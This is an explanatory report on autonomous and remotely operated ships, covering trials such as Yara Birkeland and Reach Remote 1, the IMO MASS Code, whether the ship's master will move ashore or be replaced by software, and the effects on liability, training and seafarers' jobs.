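According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly, a company set up by Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, has moved technical supervision ashore in steps. It received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025, and approval for each operator to handle two in October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three, adding Yara Birkeland to Marit and Therese, two cargo ships owned by the food wholesaler ASKO.

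On the first shift with three ships, a technician in the remote operations centre worked with crews on all three bridges. The article does not identify the masters, but the job that moved ashore was technical and the navigators stayed on board. Engineering was easier to share than navigation, for much the same reasons that engineers can already leave an engine room unattended. Kongsberg says the centre can take over and steer a ship if necessary, but its everyday work is monitoring and solving technical problems.

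The technician, Kenneth Vestly, praised the screens but said "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The trial is therefore encouraging evidence that one person ashore can support three crews, but much weaker evidence that the same person could look after three empty ships, with no crew aboard to answer questions. Two of Therese's crew told the project that they looked forward to joining their colleague ashore, so the companies clearly intend to go further.

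### The ferries ordered for Lavik–Oppedal

Norway's most ambitious plan for autonomous ferries is for an even shorter crossing, between Lavik and Oppedal on the Sognefjord. The route is 5.6 kilometres long and takes 20 minutes, according to HAV Group (2024), which is supplying the navigation technology. The ferry company Fjord1 has ordered four ships for it, each with room for 399 passengers and 120 cars.

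The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, which pays for the service, wants the ferries to run with minimal human intervention, according to Norwegian SciTech News. Its contract with Fjord1 lists 23 functions to automate and requires a control centre ashore (Ferry Shipping News, *Fjord1 and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration have signed a contract*, 2024). Workboat365 reports that automatic crossing and docking were due in 2027 and autonomous navigation in 2028.

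None of this was in service when the contract began on 1 September 2026. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reported on 28 August that the Turkish shipyard was late and that four older ferries would run the route for the first months. At that time, Fjord1 expected the new ships in the autumn and planned to test each one before putting it into service. Even without further delays, they would start as ordinary ferries with crews.

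The roads administration is the customer and can specify how much the equipment should do, but the Norwegian Maritime Authority decides how many qualified people the ship must carry. "Minimal human intervention" could therefore mean that software handles every crossing while a master and crew stay on board for the passengers.

Norway has already allowed a similar trial on the ferry Bastø Fosen VI, which began in 2020 and was due to last six months. An automatic system was expected to control most crossings, but Kongsberg said at the time that the captain would remain in charge and the bridge would be fully staffed. HAV Group likewise says its technology for the Lavik–Oppedal ferries will support seafarers. Anyone proposing to take the master off these ferries would have to satisfy the national authority that somebody else could evacuate almost 400 people.

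### An ore carrier with an empty bridge

A very large ore carrier on the open ocean, by contrast, meets little traffic but has no help nearby. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (16 June 2026) reported that four companies had agreed to study whether a Polaris Shipping ore carrier that can carry about 325,000 tonnes could use a conditional unmanned bridge during low-risk parts of a voyage, such as open-ocean passages.

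The agreement covers a concept study, so it does not authorise anyone to leave the bridge. The companies have divided the work as follows:

- Polaris will examine how its ships operate and how quickly their crews respond.
- Avikus, a developer of autonomous navigation systems, will define what the software has to do.
- HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipbuilder, will work out changes to the ship's design.
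- ABS, a classification society, will review safety and look for conflicts with existing rules.

They will publish the results as a technical report. The announcement does not specify where the master would be while the bridge is empty. Since the crew would remain on the ship, the Code's rule on presence would keep the master on board too, perhaps in a cabin or an office.

Polaris's data could be the most valuable part of its evaluation. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the company will use crew response times to help set the boundary between a staffed and an unstaffed bridge. Measurements from a working ship would clearly improve on the Polish survey, which relied on masters' memories. They would be most useful if Polaris published the slowest response times as well as the average, and included calls that woke crew members.

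ABS will probably find its largest legal gap in the training convention's rule on the bridge watch. Japanese researchers avoid the problem by assuming the law has already changed. Kondo's study of the skills remote operators will need, *自動運航船の遠隔操船者の能力要件に関する検討*, describes several possible future arrangements. In one, two seafarers leave the bridge to the software and return quickly when the ship goes outside its limits. In another, someone ashore steers the ship while the two seafarers remain on call.

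Both arrangements free the crew from watching an empty sea but keep them close enough to deal with a fire or a breakdown. It is sensible to automate no further on a ship in mid-ocean, because its remoteness makes it risky to remove the crew even though they can safely leave the bridge.

### Reach Remote 1 and other uncrewed vessels

The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 has nobody on board. It belongs to the Norwegian company Reach Subsea and carries an underwater robot for inspecting and working on offshore gas installations.

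Reach Remote 1's operator removed human support gradually. From April 2025, people on an accompanying support vessel watched it at close range while others controlled it from shore. The Norwegian Maritime Authority then issued a trading permit for it to work without the escort, and on 11 October it sailed alone to a job for Shell on the Ormen Lange gas field. Workboat365's *Reach Remote 1 Cleared for Uncrewed Offshore Operations* notes that the permit began the final phase of certification, so the vessel was earning money before full approval.

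By May 2026 the vessel also had permission to work in British waters. *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, 2026) explains how the two countries managed this without a binding international code. Norway had certified the vessel under existing IMO guidelines for approving alternatives to the usual requirements. Those guidelines closely matched the British agency's own, and the classification society DNV had surveyed the vessel independently, so the agency could accept the Norwegian certificate without repeating the checks. *Remotely Controlled Vessel Makes Port Call in Historic Milestone* (Wylie, 2026) reports that the vessel called at Aberdeen in June while operators controlled it from Norway.

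This is workable for a small vessel moving between two countries that trust each other's surveyors. It gives the owner no right to enter a third country, where the authorities could start again or refuse.

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency calls the vessel "fully autonomous", but its owner says it is entirely remote-controlled. The owner's description is more informative about command, because it means people ashore are operating the vessel rather than waiting for software to call them. None of these accounts names the master. The master must be ashore while the vessel is uncrewed, but could be the operator at the controls, a supervisor in the same room or a manager elsewhere. Regulators should specify who the master is when they announce such approvals, because that person has the authority to refuse a dangerous job.

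Reach Subsea's chief operating officer, Inge Grutle, said the trials had proved that safety and awareness of the surroundings were at least as good as on crewed vessels, and that the permit confirmed this. The permit shows that the authority found the vessel safe enough to sail alone, but a few months of work by one vessel is too little to establish an accident rate. The announcements also give no figures for lost links, near misses or interventions.

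The uncrewed vessel PIONEER spent more than 100 hours at sea under remote operation during a five-day demonstration in June 2026, with nobody physically intervening, according to Ocean News' *ACUA Ocean USV Completes Offshore Demonstration*. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, already oversees several uncrewed vessels at a time from a centre ashore in its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East. Haagensen (2026), one of its executives, acknowledges in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that people cannot always reach such a vessel immediately, so the company must plan its recovery in advance.

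Ocean Infinity has been more cautious with its larger ships. According to gCaptain, it launched its Armada fleet in 2020 as a company operating unmanned vessels. When the last of the 86-metre ships arrived, Marine Technology News' *Ocean Infinity Takes Delivery of Final Armada Fleet Vessel* described the fleet as "lean crewed", with twelve ships at work. Haagensen now argues that some missions suit an uncrewed vessel and others a small crew with support from shore.

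### Which conditions go with a master ashore

| Project | Latest reported status | People on board | Where the master is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGURI 2040 ships | Commercial service | Crew, and passengers on the ferry | On board |
| Yara Birkeland | Commercial service, with a trial of shore supervision | Small crew | On board, as far as the reports show |
| Lavik–Oppedal ferries | On order and late | Up to 399 passengers, plus crew | For the maritime authority to decide |
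| Polaris ore carrier | Concept study | Crew | On board, but possibly away from the bridge |
| Reach Remote 1 | Commercial service | Nobody | Ashore |

In the table, the master is clearly ashore only when the ship is empty. A short route has not been enough, since Yara Birkeland still carries its navigators on a voyage of about an hour. None of these projects has tried Elsayed's proposed exception for ships close to help, even on sheltered coastal routes, where it would be easiest to defend.

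The shortest routes are close to help, but they often serve ports and ferry passengers, so the water is busy or there are many people to protect. An inspection vessel may work much further from help, but it has nobody on board to rescue if it breaks down.

The sophistication of a ship's software is also a poor guide to whether anyone is on board. Genbu can dock itself but normally has eight or nine people on board, while Reach Remote 1 has none and depends on remote human operators. Authorities have so far been readier to let people control a small uncrewed vessel remotely than to let software navigate a large ship without a crew.

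Reach Remote 1 is small and carries no crew, passengers or large cargo. One vessel is not enough to show which of these features mattered most to the authorities. Yara Birkeland would be a better test if its remaining crew moved ashore, because it is a working cargo ship and its owner already has years of experience running it on the same route with people on board.

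## Whether the master's role will move ashore or disappear

If Yara Birkeland's navigators followed its technician ashore, the ship would still have a master, who would command it from an office. People who predict the end of the ship's master often have something more drastic in mind, or run several predictions together. These predictions have different supporters:

- **The master moves ashore** and commands from a remote operations centre. Companies that build and run such centres, including Kongsberg, are working towards this.
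- **Several people share the role:** successive masters, remote operators, technicians and the company. Hardly anyone campaigns for this, but the MASS Code makes room for it and some trials are heading that way.
- **Software replaces the master.** Amaxilati, in *The human element in autonomous shipping*, expects this at the highest degree of autonomy, where an operating system would take the decisions that people on board take now.

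A master could also command an unmanned vessel from the bridge of another ship rather than from shore. *MGN 703*, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's guidance on remotely operated unmanned vessels, allows the operations centre to be a crewed vessel.

### Why companies want the master ashore

The main attraction of removing the crew is lower cost. Baughen (2019), in *Who is the Master Now?*, cites an estimate that wages make up 30% of a shipowner's operating costs. Baughen also lists new expenses that would offset part of the savings, such as controllers ashore, port agents to handle cargo papers, and longer stays in port for maintenance that crews now do at sea. The ship would also need more expensive fuel, because engines that burn heavy fuel oil require a lot of maintenance.

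Moving one ship's master into an office may save nothing. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one console around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even before allowing for holidays and sickness. A master at sea covers the whole week alone, on call at night while the officers stand their watches.

The saving comes when one shore crew looks after several ships. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, quotes Håvard Nordahl of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, who wants ships to become more independent for this reason. Remote control alone was enough for Reach Remote 1 because small uncrewed vessels like it can replace large offshore ships. Krogness reports that this replacement cuts emissions by 90% and crew requirements by 75%. A cargo ship cannot shrink nearly as much because it still has to carry its cargo.

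Companies also have trouble recruiting. Krogness cites a 2021 forecast by BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping that the industry would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. That figure is a five-year-old forecast, not a count of vacancies. Nordahl expects shore work to attract people who want a normal family life, and others who may be unable to work on board, such as wheelchair users. But a remote master should be at least as well qualified as one at sea, so a shortage is a weak reason to move the master ashore unless one master can cover several ships.

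The safety of the people who stop going to sea is a stronger reason to move the work ashore, because they no longer risk drowning or losing a hand in a mooring winch. Sources differ on whether the ship itself becomes safer. *Non-Mandatory MASS Code Development*, a presentation by Batista, an IMO official, lists reducing or removing the human element as a safety opportunity. *How Can We Keep Humans in Control of Autonomous Systems?* (Aarset, 2026) quotes Stig Ole Johnsen of NTNU, who argues that taking people off the bridge does not by itself make a system safe, and that designers first have to understand the work operators do.

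Progress in navigation software supports all of these reasons, because a shore crew can supervise other ships while a ship that seldom needs help runs itself. This progress also leads some people to expect the master's role to disappear altogether.

### What became of the forecasts

In February 2026, the cargo ship Yara Birkeland still had navigators on its bridge, although it had been due to begin fully autonomous service in 2020. Uncrewed cargo ships had seemed close in the late 2010s, and Baughen began his 2019 study by announcing that they were "coming soon". Under the plan he set out for Yara Birkeland, a captain and small crew would start testing the ship in 2018, and tests of its autonomous capability would follow in 2019.

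Marit, designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people on board in July 2026 while it awaited final approval, according to Krogness. The most ambitious open-ocean cargo project is still a concept study for an ore carrier that would keep its crew.

Baughen predicted the order of events more accurately than the dates. He expected uncrewed shipping to begin with small coastal vessels, and the clearest success so far is a 24-metre vessel.

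Lützhöft and Earthy, in *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024), describe these years as a period of hype that gave way to a more measured view. Their research project, HUMANE, began in 2018 and held workshops with people from across the industry. It found that visions of autonomous shipping rested on very different assumptions about technology, law, training and costs, which their supporters often left unstated. An owner may be able to run an uncrewed ship profitably on one route, but Lützhöft and Earthy point out that nobody has made a business case for uncrewed ships in general.

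The missed dates are weak evidence about what the software can do. Kongsberg kept people on Yara Birkeland's bridge to comply with the law, so the ship might have kept its crew even with flawless software. The delays are better evidence that approval and money determine the pace of the transition, and a forecast based only on technical progress leaves out both. Lützhöft and Earthy expect people to stay involved in running ships "in some capacity", which could mean as a master or in a quite different role.

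### Dividing the master's work

A traditional master oversees navigation, manages the crew, deals with the authorities and signs for the cargo. On an uncrewed ship, these jobs can go to different people. Technicians monitor the machinery from shore, remote operators steer, and a separate company may run the control centre. Baughen expects port agents to take over much of the cargo work, including issuing bills of lading, which serve as receipts for the cargo and often determine who may collect it.

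The titles of master and remote operator are starting to overlap. The MCA defines a remote operator as anyone with suitable experience who is engaged in the remote operation, "including the Master". The master of a small unmanned vessel may therefore be the person at the controls, although masters of large conventional ships leave most of the steering to others.

Specialists may do each of these jobs better than one overworked master, but dividing the work can create a danger that no single specialist can see. Suppose a technician notices that an engine is running hot and limits its power. Meanwhile, a remote operator has planned to round a headland against a strong current, and a port agent has promised the cargo for the next morning. Each decision is reasonable, but together they send a ship with too little power towards a rocky coast.

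On a conventional ship, the master would probably hear about all three early in the day. At a remote operations centre, the master on duty is responsible for connecting them, but a master whose shift began an hour ago may know only what the previous one thought worth mentioning. Someone must therefore still be in command when the work is divided, but the job becomes more about coordination than seamanship.

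### One master for several ships

IMO has left the question of whether one master may command several ships for the experience-building phase. The adopted Code does not expressly allow the practice or set a maximum number of ships per master.

IMO does give flag states ways to control how one remote operations centre runs several ships. It wants each ship to have a separate manning document and the centre to have an overall plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Each flag state that issued one of the manning documents should approve the plan, so if three ships fly three flags, any of the three authorities can object to it. When a centre with approval for one ship adds a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval. Consoles that show alerts from several ships should group them by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to another console.

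China proposed that the form for a centre's certificate include an entry for "remote operation capacity". In *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) objected that the draft Code did not define the term, and that the proposed form tied a centre to a single ship although one workstation might connect to several. The adopted forms have no entry for capacity, but they have a space for the centre's limitations, and the examples include the number of control stations and the "human element". A flag state could use this space to cap the number of ships per master.

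Research on workload does not establish how many ships one master can safely cover either. In the Trondheim simulator, participants watching three ferries instead of one were less likely to take over in time only when the deadline was very short. They had to both watch and steer the ferries. A master with a qualified operator at each ship's console would have a job closer to a duty manager's and might be able to cover more ships.

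The difficulty for such a master is that two ships may need a decision at once. If each of *n* ships needs the master's full attention for a share *p* of the time, and their problems are unrelated, the chance that at least two need it at a given moment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With an invented value of 5% for *p*, the results are:

| Ships under one master | Chance that two or more need the master at once | Hours a week |
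|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 14.5 |

Going from three ships to six doubles the fleet but multiplies the overlap by about four and a half. The real figure could be higher, because one gale or network failure can affect every ship in an area.

Krogness reports that in the SEAMLESS project, the remote crew's screens normally show only the most critical information about each ship and switch to a full view when one has a problem. If several ships have problems at the same time, another remote crew takes over responsibility.

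If one ship is in trouble, its master should stay with it, so it makes sense to hand over the master's other ships, which are still sailing normally. The crew that takes them over must already know them well, since an emergency may leave no time to learn. A centre could keep a master in reserve for this, but that would reduce the saving. If three masters have three ships each and a fourth is in reserve, there are four masters on duty for nine ships, or 2.25 ships per master instead of three.

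### Whether software could be the master

Under British law, a fully autonomous ship would have no master. Baughen argues that nobody has command or charge of a ship when software does all the navigating.

Naming someone else as master would not solve this problem. Baughen notes that all 19 national associations that answered the Comité Maritime International's questionnaire rejected both the chief programmer and any designated person not immediately involved in operating the ship.

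The MASS Code requires a human master in every mode of operation. IMO says that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so crew and remote operators must always be ready to take over. If software overcame those limitations, this practical reason for keeping people involved would lose much of its force, and IMO could drop the requirement from a later code. States would then have to argue that a ship with no human master was still "in the charge of a master" under the law of the sea, which is much harder than arguing that the master may be ashore.

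Baughen sees another obstacle in the collision regulations, which require a lookout "by sight and hearing". He thinks this requires a human, though not necessarily one on board. The IMO's Code is more permissive. It lets an autonomous navigation system maintain situational awareness itself as long as people can supervise it.

### Judgement or blame

A ship could still legally have a human master who does little more than approve plans drawn up by software. Approval can still involve judgement. On many conventional ships, a junior officer prepares the voyage plan and the master approves it while remaining in command. But that master can ask the officer why the route passes so close to a shoal, check the chart and send the plan back.

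A remote master needs equivalent ways to challenge the software. Aarset describes "meaningful human control", under which people keep their awareness of the situation, their authority to decide and their ability to intervene. Exercising all three takes time. If a master has six ships and the software on each submits a revised plan every four hours, the master will receive 12 plans in an eight-hour shift. Checking each plan for 20 minutes would take half the shift. Two minutes per plan would take less than half an hour in total, but would hardly be enough to consider the depths, the weather and the places of shelter along the way.

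A company could test whether a master is really checking the software's plans by including faulty plans in a simulator exercise and recording how many the master finds. If the master approves nearly all of the faulty plans, the human check adds little except someone to blame. Counting how often a master rejects plans is not enough, because good software may seldom need correcting.

Under the British regulations that Baughen cites, a breach of the collision rules can lead to two years in prison for the owner, the master or anyone else responsible for the ship's conduct at the time. Baughen thinks a controller ashore would probably commit no offence if defective software caused the breach, unless the controller realised what was about to happen and failed to intervene. This would protect controllers from blame for faults they could not have known about, but it could also favour controllers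 who pay the least attention.

He also assumed that a controller would be the master only while steering or monitoring the ship. Under the MASS Code, the master is responsible at all times, so a master who was asleep when the software failed might find it harder to avoid blame.

Some of the responsibility could fall on others. Baughen asks whether the software's manufacturer might count as a person responsible for the ship's conduct, but leaves the matter open. In the Code, the IMO wants companies that develop or operate the software to be accountable for it, but specifies no penalty.

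According to IMO records, in May 2026 one state wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability for highly autonomous ships. Under strict liability, a victim can claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, so it would matter less whether the master was to blame for an accident. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

### Where future remote masters would come from

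Today's remote masters can draw on years at sea, but their successors may not be able to. Officers gain much of the sea service they need for a master's certificate while serving in junior posts, which uncrewed ships do not have.

The MASS Code helps existing masters more than future ones. Paragraph 14.5.1 lets remote work count as sea service only for renewing a certificate, so a newcomer would still have to find a ship to train on.

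The shortage could go unnoticed for years. Suppose a country has 100 remote masters who each work for 25 years, so that four retire every year. If no new officers qualified, 96 would still be at work after one year and 60 after ten. Replacing the 40 who had retired would then take several more years, because the first recruits would have to start their training from the beginning.

Officers will go on training aboard conventional ships for a long time, and remote operations centres can recruit them. But this takes experienced people from ships that are already short of officers, and it works only while the conventional fleet is much larger than the uncrewed one. Small crews may be a more immediate threat to the training of masters than uncrewed ships, because a ship with a crew of three has a master but may have no junior officer learning to become one.

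Simulators can give trainees more emergencies in a week than most officers meet in years, but they are less suited to teaching someone to notice small changes over a long, uneventful voyage.

Authorities could also create a separate qualification for remote command. The MCA is working on national standards for remote operators, and its current definition includes "recognised or certifiable experience" without specifying that operators must gain it at sea. If the STCW-level qualification expected under the Code includes sea service, the wheelchair users whom Nordahl hopes to recruit may be unable to qualify. They could qualify if it covers only knowledge and skill, but regulators would then need a convincing way to test judgement in someone who has never worked at sea.

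The revision of STCW is an obvious opportunity to decide whether the master's role should move ashore or disappear. Appleton reports that IMO has brought the revision's expected completion date forward from 2031/32 to 2029/30, about the time it hopes to adopt the mandatory MASS Code.

### Jobs for seafarers from developing countries

The Cook Islands raised the effect on jobs at the safety committee's session in May 2026. According to IMO, its delegation was concerned that the draft Code considered the human element too little. The delegation asked how IMO would ensure a just and equitable transition to other work for the large number of seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries. The committee also heard calls for the experience-building phase to consider the effects on countries that supply seafarers.

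Supporters of remote operation reply that it will create jobs ashore, and Krogness presents "more seafarers on land" as good news for an industry short of workers. That may well be true for many officers, but it is less convincing for crews as a whole, because one shore crew is supposed to replace several at sea. A 75% cut in crew requirements, like the one Krogness reports for Reach Remote 1, leaves one job where there were four. The forecast shortage was also of officers, and a ship's cook or deckhand has no obvious equivalent job in a control room.

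The new posts may also be outside the countries where seafarers live. Seafarers can work on foreign ships while their families stay at home, but a job at a centre in Norway or Japan would usually require them to move there and get permission to work.

Companies could instead put the centres where seafarers live. The Code requires only that a centre be in a suitable location that does not affect its ability to control the ship, so it need not be in the ship's flag state or the owner's country. An owner could employ experienced officers at a centre in Manila, for example, and might pay them less than in Oslo. The centre would need reliable data links and an authority able to inspect it. The committee heard in May that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships. During the experience-building phase, IMO could ask companies to report how many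 posts they have removed at sea and created ashore, at what rank and in which countries.
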